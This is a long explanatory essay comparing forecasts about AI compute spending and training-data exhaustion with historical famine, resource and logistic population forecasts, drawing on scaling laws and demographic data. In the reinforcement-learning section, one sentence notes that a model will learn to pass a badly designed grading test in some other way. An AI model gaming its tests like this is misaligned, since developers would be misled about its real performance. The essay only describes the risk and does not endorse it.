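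But this kind of momentum lasts years, while population momentum lasts for generations. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a decade, and companies can renegotiate contracts or resell capacity. Investment decisions can also change much faster than fertility. Between January and July the four big companies raised their combined spending plans for 2026 by at least $80 billion, and they could presumably cut them as quickly. Only a catastrophe could change the world's fertility by that proportion in six months. The few boards of directors making these investment decisions also watch each other closely and answer to the same investors, so their decisions are likely to change together.

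The comparison fails more badly on the effect of falling costs. As more children survived, parents needed fewer births to reach the family size they wanted, but companies have no comparable target for computing. If the price of a calculation halves and customers use three times as many, total spending rises by half. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same effect in AI, where computing costs are plummeting but usage is growing faster. The effect depends on customers continuing to find new uses as prices fall, and that could stop.

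Investment in AI computing power doesn't currently look much like a falling birth rate, because companies want more chips than they can get. It would look more like one if the big companies cut their investment plans in a year when chips and power were easy to buy.

### Growth to 2030

Existing plans are the first reason to expect growth to continue. TrendForce expects the nine cloud companies to raise their spending by another 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion, and it recently raised that estimate from 50%. Amazon and Google have told investors to expect substantially higher spending next year. The lenders financing Anthropic's chips describe the deal as the first in a programme of more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion.

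Forecasts of spending have also been too low. Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026), so caution about cash flow has not held spending down this year. The five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry for a few more years by taking capacity from other uses. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If their models raise productivity enough to speed up economic growth, spending can also grow for longer before budgets limit it.

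The case for a slowdown rests on how much the companies would have to spend. For chip sales to keep growing 2.5-fold a year while chips improve by 30% a year, spending would have to almost double every year, reaching about $13 trillion in 2030, or around 40% of today's US economy. Even 70% growth a year would take spending to $8 trillion. The cloud companies have already used up most of their spare cash, so the money would have to come from lenders and shareholders. They can withdraw funding much faster than an electricity grid can grow. *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that some of the extra spending will go on more expensive memory rather than more computing. The labs will also run out of computing capacity to take over from other users.

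Investment looks fairly secure for the next year or so, because the companies have ordered much of the equipment and set aside the money. After that, the arithmetic makes slower percentage growth more likely, and chip sales seem unlikely to still be growing 2.5-fold a year in 2030 unless AI has begun to transform the economy by then. Slower growth does not mean that computing power will level off. Even if spending stayed flat from now on, the installed stock would grow about tenfold in five years, and most of the companies plan to spend more.

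## Famine forecasts and the growth of the food supply

Rapid population growth ended because parents had fewer children, but in the 1960s many forecasters expected food to run out first. Their argument dated back to *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), by the English clergyman Thomas Malthus. He argued that unchecked population would grow geometrically, doubling every 25 years as it had in North America, while food would at best grow arithmetically, by a fixed amount every 25 years. If both started at 1, population would reach 512 after 225 years and food only 10.

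A population can't outgrow its food supply for long, so Malthus concluded that something must always hold it down. Either couples marry later and have fewer children, or hunger, disease and war kill more people. In his model, better harvests only postpone shortages, because a population that grows geometrically eventually overtakes a food supply that grows arithmetically.

By 2023, when those 225 years ended, world population had grown about eightfold, from roughly 1 billion to 8 billion. Nobody measured world food output in 1798, but it must have grown at least eightfold, and probably somewhat more than tenfold, since people now eat better. Malthus's guess about food was therefore quite good. He expected checks to keep population well below the 512 figure, so it was never a forecast. But he didn't foresee that couples would choose small families while food was becoming more plentiful. Famine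 may have been a fairly minor check even in earlier centuries. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) concludes that everyday malnutrition and disease probably did more to limit population.

### The predictions of 1968

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968), which Paul Ehrlich wrote with Anne Ehrlich, put dates on Malthus's argument. It begins with the statement that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over".

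According to Ehrlich, food production in poor countries had been falling behind population since about 1958. Harvests then failed in 1965 and 1966, reducing the food available per person worldwide by 2%, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Harvests recovered in 1967, but Ehrlich attributed this largely to good weather. He was probably right, but bad weather had also caused much of the shortage, which he treated as part of a trend.

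Some of the predictions below come from the book, including Ehrlich's revised edition of 1971, and the last two from later statements.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s (1968) | About 3.3 million people died in great famines |
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s and 1980s (1971) | Nearly 5.5 million died in major famines |
| The world death rate will rise substantially (1968) | It fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023 |
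| India can't feed 200 million more people by 1980 (1968) | India added about 175 million and became self-sufficient in food |
| The planet's capacity to support humanity will break down within 15 years (1970) | It did not |
| There is a fair chance that England will not exist in 2000 | England still exists |

The figure for the 1970s is the sum of the entries in the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025), which lists famines that killed at least 100,000 people. *Should we fear falling birth rates more than overpopulation?* (Perry, 2026) gives the total for both decades. The death rates come from Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, and the last two predictions come from the Pulitzer Center's *The Unrealized Horrors of Population Explosion* (2015).

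Famine deaths are a narrow measure of hunger. Many more people die because years of poor food have left them too weak to survive an infection. The Conversation, in a partial defence of the book, puts the number of young children who die from malnutrition at about 8,500 a day, or 3.1 million a year. At that rate, hunger would kill more than 150 million people in fifty years. But Ehrlich predicted an unstoppable surge within about a decade, and a surge on that scale would have shown up in the death rate. (A young population can also lower the death rate, but life expectancy, which doesn't depend on the age mix, rose from 57 years to 73.)

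The table omits the three scenarios that are the book's most lurid passages, because Ehrlich called them "just possibilities, not predictions". Two end in nuclear attacks, and in the one he offered as cheerful, as many as half a billion people starve. The scenarios still show what he considered plausible.

The population half of the forecast held up well. Ehrlich thought that world population was doubling about every 37 years. It doubled in 43, from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011 (Cambridge University Press, 2017). The prediction about India came from Raymond Ewell, whom Ehrlich quoted as an expert. Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* reports that the country grew from 548 million people in 1971 to 683 million in 1981. That pace would add about 175 million people over the thirteen years of Ewell's forecast, which is close to the increase he predicted, but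 he was wrong about the harvests.

Larger harvests explain only part of the fall in famine deaths. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. War and government policy caused many of the worst famines, including China's famine of 1958–62, the deadliest on the list. The largest famine of the 1970s was in Bangladesh, where food per person had not fallen, according to Our World in Data. Floods made people expect a shortage, buyers and traders hoarded food, and prices rose beyond what the poor could pay. Famine deaths have risen again in recent years, mostly because of wars.

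### How farmers grew more food

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall. When farmers gave them a lot of nitrogen, the heads of grain grew so heavy that the stalks toppled and much of the crop spoiled. In Mexico, the American plant scientist Norman Borlaug and his colleagues crossed local wheats with short-stemmed plants descended from a Japanese variety. The new wheat could hold up a heavy head, and it put more of its growth into grain and less into straw. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did the same for rice and released a short variety called IR8 in 1966.

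The short plants let farmers use far more fertiliser. Crops need nitrogen to make protein but can't take it directly from the air. Factories combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, to make ammonia for fertiliser. World use of nitrogen fertiliser has risen roughly tenfold since 1961.

Plants can use that much nitrogen only if they have enough water, so the new seeds did best on irrigated land. Wells and canals also let farmers plant in the dry season. The new rice matured faster than the old and was less sensitive to day length, and many farmers with irrigation began to grow two crops a year.

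Dense fields of a single variety, planted again and again, are also ideal for pests. Farmers sprayed pesticides, and breeders developed varieties that resisted insects and disease. Spraying sometimes made pest problems worse. In Indonesia, insecticides killed the spiders that ate the brown planthopper, and the planthopper then destroyed large areas of rice. The government banned 57 insecticides for use on rice in 1986, and harvests kept rising. Ehrlich had described the same mechanism in 1968, in mites that became pests after DDT killed the insects that ate them.

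According to the Breakthrough Institute, Indian farmers learned to grow three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land. India's average wheat yield took about three decades to triple. The next table gives rounded world figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

| | 1961 | 2022 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.1 billion | 8.0 billion | 2.6× |
| Cereal yield, tonnes per hectare | 1.35 | 4.2 | 3.1× |
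| Wheat yield, tonnes per hectare | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3.4× |
| Rice yield, tonnes per hectare | 1.9 | 4.7 | 2.5× |
| Land growing cereals, hectares | 650 million | 730 million | 1.1× |
| Food supply, calories per person per day | 2,200 | 2,950 | 1.3× |

Cereal yields rose almost linearly, by about 47 kilograms per hectare a year, so their percentage growth slowed from over 3% a year to about 1%. Yields grew arithmetically, as Malthus assumed, but fast enough to outpace population.

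### A limit that moves

The number of people that cereal farming can support (P) depends on the area of land under cereals (A), the yield per hectare (Y), and the amount of cereal each person needs per year, including animal feed (c).

P = A × Y / c

In 1961, the world grew about 285 kilograms of cereals per person. At that amount per person and the 1961 yield of 1.35 tonnes per hectare, today's 730 million hectares would support about 3.5 billion people (730 million × 1.35 / 0.285). That was almost exactly the world's population when *The Population Bomb* came out. At today's yields, the same land would support nearly 11 billion people with the same amount each. The famine forecast was roughly what this arithmetic gives if yields stay fixed. The ceiling K in the S-curve formula is constant, but the ceiling set by food supply rose about as fast as the population.

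Ehrlich called the new grains the most promising way to reduce the famines he expected, and thought they could at least double yields under good conditions. But he worried about pests and considered it foolish to plan on both higher yields and slower population growth. In the revised edition of his book, he said the new crops would help for "a decade or two" at best. Even Borlaug, in his 1970 Nobel lecture, thought they would provide enough food for only about three decades, but yields are still rising more than fifty years later.

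The improvement also came sooner than the experts expected. Ehrlich quoted the forecaster Louis Bean, who thought India's grain harvest of about 95 million tons could go no higher for the time being. Bean gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for two or three years. According to Indian government figures, the harvest was 94 million tons the next year, then 99 million, then 108 million.

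Forecasts that AI developers will run out of human-written text raise the same question as famine forecasts, because the limit depends on how much a model can learn from each token.

### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, was a more careful attempt to find the limits. They wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business leaders. Their computer model, World3, tracked population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources and pollution, and how each affected the others. For example, factories make machines for building more factories, which speeds up growth, but they also use up ore and pollute farmland.

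In the model's standard run, industry uses the richest ores first, so mining takes a growing share of investment. Eventually too little investment is left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, farmers get less fertiliser and machinery, food per person drops and death rates rise. Industrial output peaks early in the twenty-first century, and population peaks some decades later because births and the effects of pollution respond slowly.

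When the researchers doubled the initial resources, industry grew larger and pollution caused the collapse instead. Better technology delayed the decline, but the runs that avoided it before 2100 also held population and industrial capital steady.

Growth continues past 2000 in the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, although Reason's obituary describes the book as a projection of "imminent economic collapse". The researchers who built the model also said its runs were not exact predictions. A group at the University of Sussex made a stronger criticism in 1973, arguing that in the model, demands on the planet grew exponentially while technology improved only in limited steps. When the group added small but continuous improvements, it could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The result therefore depended heavily on how fast the researchers assumed the limits could move.

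*A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the model's standard run better than the runs with advanced technology or a stabilised population. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) used newer data and a later version of the model. It found the closest matches were a run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. In both runs, growth stops within a few decades of 2020.

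These comparisons show that the model described growth reasonably well, which is more than most critics allowed. They are much weaker evidence for a collapse, because the runs stay close together until about 2020, just as an exponential and an S-curve do in their early decades. A good match with the rising part is therefore little help in predicting what comes next.

### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought resources would become more plentiful. When something grows scarce, its price rises, so people look for more of it, waste less or switch to something else. In 1980 Simon offered to bet on this, and Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals' combined price, adjusted for inflation, was above $1,000 in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was below, they would pay him.

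World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but the price of the metals fell by more than half. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The timing helped Simon. Metals were expensive in 1980 after a decade of high commodity prices, and a cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) repeated the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Commodity prices often swing widely over a decade for reasons unrelated to long-term supply (Cambridge University Press).

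Over a longer period the evidence favours Simon. The Wilson Quarterly's *Doom and Demography* reports that an index of industrial commodity prices fell by almost 80% after inflation between 1900 and 1999, even though world economic output rose about eighteenfold. Prices can rise in most decades and still fall over a century if the few declines are steep enough. A century of prices is a much better test than one bet, although the index covers more than the five metals.

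### What the higher yields cost

In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) maintained that their basic message had become even more important. In 2015, Paul Ehrlich said that timetables mean something very different to an ecologist than to most people. That remark is hard to reconcile with the original book, in which he wrote that "the next nine years will probably tell the story".

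Ehrlich also argued in 1968 that if he was wrong, people would still be better fed and happier because of the effort to limit population. This ignores the harm that acting on a false alarm can do. In his optimistic scenario, the United States stops sending food to India in 1974, which could have killed many people in a country that was becoming self-sufficient in food.

The defenders' best argument is that farmers raised yields partly by running down resources and polluting their surroundings. In the Indian state of Punjab, where the new wheat was most successful, people pump groundwater about one and a half times as fast as it refills. Nitrogen washing off fields feeds algae, whose decay uses up the oxygen in coastal waters. According to The Conversation, scientists still warn that growing single crops with heavy pesticide use may backfire.

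Avoiding one predicted famine doesn't guarantee avoiding the next. Breeders can't keep shortening stems, and wheat yields in France, already among the highest in the world, have barely risen since the 1990s. But many poor countries still have low yields that existing methods could raise, and some rich countries have cut nitrogen use without losing output. Defenders of the famine forecasts are right that past success can't prove food supply will always keep up, but they would need evidence that the limit on food production has stopped rising.

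A rising price is part of the evidence that a limit is binding, but a single spike isn't enough. The limit is probably binding if the inflation-adjusted price keeps rising for decades even though buyers switch to substitutes and producers spend more to expand supply. Consumption per person would then stagnate or fall.

Food hasn't met that test. The Wilson Quarterly reports that corn, wheat and rice each became more than 70% cheaper between 1900 and 1998. That series ends near a low point, and by 2022 the FAO's index of food prices, adjusted for inflation, was about as high as in the mid-1970s. But energy costs, demand for biofuels and war explain much of the increase, and food supply per person kept growing.

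Prices can also fail to reflect a limit when nobody pays for the resource that is running out. Many Indian farmers pay little or nothing for the groundwater they pump, so its depletion barely affects the price of wheat, and the depth of the water table is a better warning. In the 1990s, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on trends such as global temperature and fish catches per person, but Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare.

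## Limits on training data and the ways around them

Forecasts that AI will run out of text have the same form as Malthus's argument about food. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), text on the web grows roughly linearly while the computing power used for training grows exponentially, which makes data "the true limiting factor". In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) write that web text grows by 3% a year and training compute grows fourfold a year.

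Developers could respond by training ever larger models on the same text, but a formula from 2022 shows why the gains would shrink.

### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts, and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. At a loss of 1.92, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 15%. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that links this loss to the model's size, data and compute.

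Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. The constants A and B set the size of those terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

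The original fit gave E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the fitting software had stopped too early. They refitted the model to data read off a published chart and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.0, B = 2,085.4, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

The table shows the avoidable loss, L − E, under both sets of constants. The first four rows fix the training data at 1.4 trillion tokens.

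| Parameters | Tokens | Avoidable loss, original fit | Avoidable loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.181 | 0.112 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.160 | 0.092 |
| Infinitely many | 1.4 trillion | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.113 | 0.069 |

If the training data is fixed, even an infinitely large model still has 63% of the avoidable loss under the original constants and 48% under the corrected ones. Increasing both the parameters and the text tenfold leaves less avoidable loss than that under either set of constants.

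Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Trained with about the same compute, it outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so under this rule the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year.

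The formula assumes that every token is new and that all tokens are equally useful. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) stresses the first assumption, that the model sees each piece of text exactly once. Most ways around the limit violate one of these assumptions.

### The forecast and its revision

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), is the one people quote today. It predicts that developers will use the full supply of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

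The supply estimate summarized in Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* starts with Google's index, which the researchers put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they arrived at a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on, but that training on it several times could multiply its value by up to five. The summary gives the resulting stock as about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

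"Will We Run Out of Data?" combines two projections of demand for training data. One continues the historical growth of datasets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from expected training compute and applies Hoffmann's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers use well over 20, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run, and that would make demand reach the supply of text a year or more earlier.

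Epoch AI attributes the later date to two findings. Carefully filtered web pages train models better than collections of books and papers, which multiplied the estimated stock of good text by five. Other researchers then showed that models can be trained on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together these findings raised the estimate at least tenfold in two years.

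The earlier date was in doubt even before the revision came out. In April 2024, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) described headlines saying that the largest models could run out of new text that year, although the study's leader didn't expect AI companies to feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

### How much text recent models use

The forecast period has begun, and some developers still publish the size of their training sets. The first three figures below come from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), and the others come from the developers' reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

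| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | about 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion |

If the largest of these datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year since Llama 3, they would have reached about 90 trillion tokens by 2026. DeepSeek's is a little over a third of that, and about a ninth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If the old growth rate resumed, developers would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2028. If datasets kept doubling every two years, they would reach that size in 2032 or 2033. The forecast therefore still looks reasonable given its own assumptions, at least for developers who publish their dataset sizes. The leading closed labs may use much more data.

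The slowdown doesn't prove that text is scarce. Developers may simply have found better uses for their computing power.

The totals also don't show how much of the material is human writing. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 open models or groups of models. The documentation adequately covered the size of the training data for 37 of them, but the mix of subjects for only three. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an unusually open case. Web and question-answering text makes up 5.3 of the 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data, about a quarter. Most of the rest is worked mathematics, code reasoning, planning, games and rewritten text. A dataset like that can keep growing long after its developers stop finding new human text.

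### Repeating and filtering text

Repetition is the way around the limit with the best measurements. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, compared a model that read 178 billion different tokens once with one of the same size that read 44 billion tokens four times. The second finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. From about 400 such runs they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

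D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original text, sixteen passes about 10.5 times, and forty passes about 15 times. The formula never gives more than 16 times the original text, however many passes there are.

Kim and colleagues showed that even this estimate is too optimistic for ordinary training methods, because after enough passes a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, but left most such runs out of their fit. Kim and colleagues countered the problem by using up to 30 times the usual *weight decay*, a setting that discourages memorising by keeping a model's parameters small, and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, with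 unlimited computing power, this combination would match the standard method while using about a fifth of the data. In a test on mathematical text, their averaged models did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, and DeepSeek's dataset is about 165,000 times larger. They predict that the saving will persist at larger scales, but they extrapolated that prediction from a fitted curve.

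Repeating data can work even better in later stages of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when models learn from long worked solutions, several passes over a small set can beat one pass over a larger set with the same compute.

Filtering removes lower-quality text so that a model learns more from each remaining token. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues describe, discarding half of an already cleaned web dataset gave the best model. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering mainly helps with noisy data. Stricter filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run must repeat it more often. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites work showing that the benefit of filtering therefore depends on the compute budget, so a developer with enough compute may do better with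 fresh text of lower quality than with repeated text of higher quality.

Muennighoff and colleagues achieved one of the larger gains by mixing computer code into the training text, which could help as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tasks that involved only ordinary language.

These gains matter most outside English, because most other languages have far less text. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

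### Synthetic text and model collapse

*Synthetic* text is text that a model writes for training models, and there could be a great deal of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is about 36 trillion words a year, close to their estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages.

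The main worry is *model collapse*, in which models get worse by learning from other models' output. *Model Collapse* (2026), a post on the AI-critical blog The AI Downside, describes how Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. Rare material disappears first, and the output drifts towards a bland average.

Suppose one document in every 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a new model learns from 1,000 documents that the previous model wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, the new model never learns it and can't pass it on to the next model. After several generations, most such facts are gone.

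In the example, the fact can't disappear if every generation also trains on the original human documents. Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which mixing human and synthetic text, or using more varied data, reduced the damage. Checking the output and discarding mistakes also helps, where checking is possible. Collapse is mainly a danger when models train repeatedly on unfiltered output that has replaced human text.

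Developers have good reason to avoid those conditions. The AI Downside reports a Pew Research Center finding that AI seems to have contributed to over a third of the pages added to the web since ChatGPT came out. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages from its web data to reduce the risk of collapse. Developers also still have archives from before 2022, so AI-written pages mostly reduce the quality of new text.

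Learning from a model's output can even help. Kim and colleagues trained a model to imitate another of the same size and design, and the student's loss was lower than the teacher's. A.X K2's developers generated new training data with open models stronger than their own. That can help a weaker developer catch up, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from.

The yield of synthetic text is harder to express as a single number than the yield of repetition, because it depends heavily on which model writes the text and what it writes about. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues called the evidence mixed, with the clearest successes in mathematics, programming and games.

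### Images and video

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images were equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of text and its videos to about 1,350 trillion. Even if these tokens were as useful as text for training a language model, they would only roughly quadruple the raw stock. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, that would postpone the shortage by less than two years.

Adding images to the training data may still help a model learn more from text. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on text and images together from an early stage, and finds that training on each improves performance on the other.

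Video matters more for robots, which have no equivalent of the written web. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a company that trained its system on more than a million hours of human video. At Epoch AI's rate of about 30 tokens per second of video, a million hours is about 108 billion tokens, or a third of one per cent of DeepSeek's dataset.

### Tasks that a computer can check

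Reinforcement learning needs the least human text. The developer gives the model a task, such as a programming problem, and the model makes many attempts. A program tests each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model generates its own training material, and people supply only the task and the tests.

This can be done on a very large scale. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on a Chinese model released in July 2026, says that the model's developers created 51.2 million *sandboxes* (isolated virtual computers in which the model could act) for training and evaluation.

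Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. The difference is only indirect evidence that reinforcement learning helps, because reasoning models also use more computing power on each answer. But a shortage of text clearly hasn't stopped progress.

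Reinforcement learning doesn't completely replace human text. A model that has read nothing would almost never solve a programming problem by chance, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Once a model always succeeds at a task, further attempts teach it almost nothing, and developers must find harder tasks. The test that grades the model's attempts also has to measure what the developer wants, or the model will learn to pass it in some other way.

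The method works best where a program can check the answer. Software can run tests on code and check a formal proof line by line. No program can reliably determine whether a legal strategy is wise or a diagnosis is based on the right factors. Developers can have people grade such answers, which is slow and expensive, or use another model, which may make the same mistakes as the first. Training on checkable problems may also improve a model's other work, as the benefit of adding code to training data suggests, but Villalobos and colleagues thought it unclear by how much.

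### How far the comparison with food holds

Forecasters of both food and text shortages measured a stock, compared it with growing demand, and projected a date without accounting for substitutes. For food, the main omission was higher yields. For text, the first forecast left out filtered web pages and repeated training on the same text, and the date projected in 2024 still doesn't account for synthetic text or reinforcement learning.

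The data forecasters were much less alarmed than Ehrlich. They discussed substitutes at length and said they expected them to work. Their dates have been repeated more widely than that expectation. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, repeats the 2026–2032 range as when good public text will be nearly exhausted, but doesn't mention that the forecasters thought developers would probably find a way around the shortage.

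A shortage of text would also have different consequences from a shortage of food, because training doesn't use up a dataset the way eating uses up a harvest. If developers found no new text at all, their models would improve more slowly but wouldn't get worse.

The data problem is harder than the food problem in one respect, because demand grows faster. A threefold rise in crop yields can keep up with 2% annual population growth for 55 years, but a threefold gain in the supply of text lasts only about fifteen months when demand grows 2.4-fold a year. Filtering and repetition are one-off gains, so by themselves they only delay the shortage. Synthetic text and reinforcement learning could last longer, because developers can expand both by adding computing power.

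One food can also replace another more easily than one kind of training data can. A country short of wheat can eat rice, but solved equations are a poor substitute for a doctor's notes. The limit on data may therefore have eased considerably for code and mathematics but hardly at all for work that depends on judgement.

Companies' purchases fit that view. According to 姚, revenue has grown eighteenfold at Snorkel AI, which sells training data built on experts' knowledge. To build a system that finds patients with one type of cancer, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, then refined them against 3,200 real records that experts had labelled by hand. AI companies have also begun buying used books in orders of up to a million, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*.

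The sums spent on data are still small. Epoch AI suggested testing whether data has become the bottleneck by checking whether labs spend more on it than on computing. Investors value Snorkel at about $3.5 billion, or 0.5% of what the four big cloud companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment this year.

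## S-curves fitted to population and why they failed too

Forecasters who expected food or text to run out usually misjudged how far the limit could move. Others built a limit into their formula. They assumed that population would level off, fitted an S-curve to past censuses and read the final population from the fit. This method also produced forecasts that were far too low, although it sounds more cautious than extending an exponential. Demographers who expected growth to stop used better methods, but these also produced forecasts that were far too low.

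### Verhulst's equation

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the equation for the S-curve in 1838 and later named the curve *logistic*. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, translates the argument. Verhulst started from exponential growth, in which the increase is proportional to the population N:

dN/dt = rN

Here dN/dt is the speed at which N changes, and r is the growth rate. Verhulst reasoned that once farmers had occupied all the good land, a growing population would find it harder and harder to feed itself. The equation therefore needed a second term to slow growth, and the simplest choice was one proportional to the square of the population:

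dN/dt = rN − cN²

The constant c measures how strongly crowding slows growth. If K stands for r/c, the equation becomes:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The solution is the S-curve formula from the first section, with r in place of s.

K is the ceiling, which biologists call the carrying capacity. In a country without migration, it is the population at which births no longer exceed deaths. In the equation, K equals r divided by c, and forecasters usually estimate both r and c from the same population counts. They can't measure K separately, as they could a physical quantity like the area of farmland. If better medicine raises r and c stays the same, the ceiling rises too.

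Verhulst knew that the squared term was a guess, and wrote that one could make infinitely many hypotheses about how growth slows. According to Macmillan's *The Logistic Equation*, he predicted that Belgium's population would never exceed 9.4 million, based on its size in 1815, 1830 and 1845, when it was between 4 and 4.5 million. Belgium now has nearly 12 million people.

### Pearl and Reed's curve

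Scholars largely forgot Verhulst's work. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed, both at Johns Hopkins University, arrived at the same equation independently and applied it to the United States. They used the thirteen censuses from 1790 to 1910, over which the population grew from 3.9 million to 92 million. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give the fitted curve as:

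N(t) = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 × e^(−0.03133t))

N is in millions and t is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is therefore about 197 million. The inflection point falls in 1914, so every census that Pearl and Reed used came before it.

The curve is within about 3% of all thirteen counts. It matches the 1790, 1850 and 1910 counts exactly, but a curve with three adjustable constants can usually pass through three points, so only the other ten counts test the fit.

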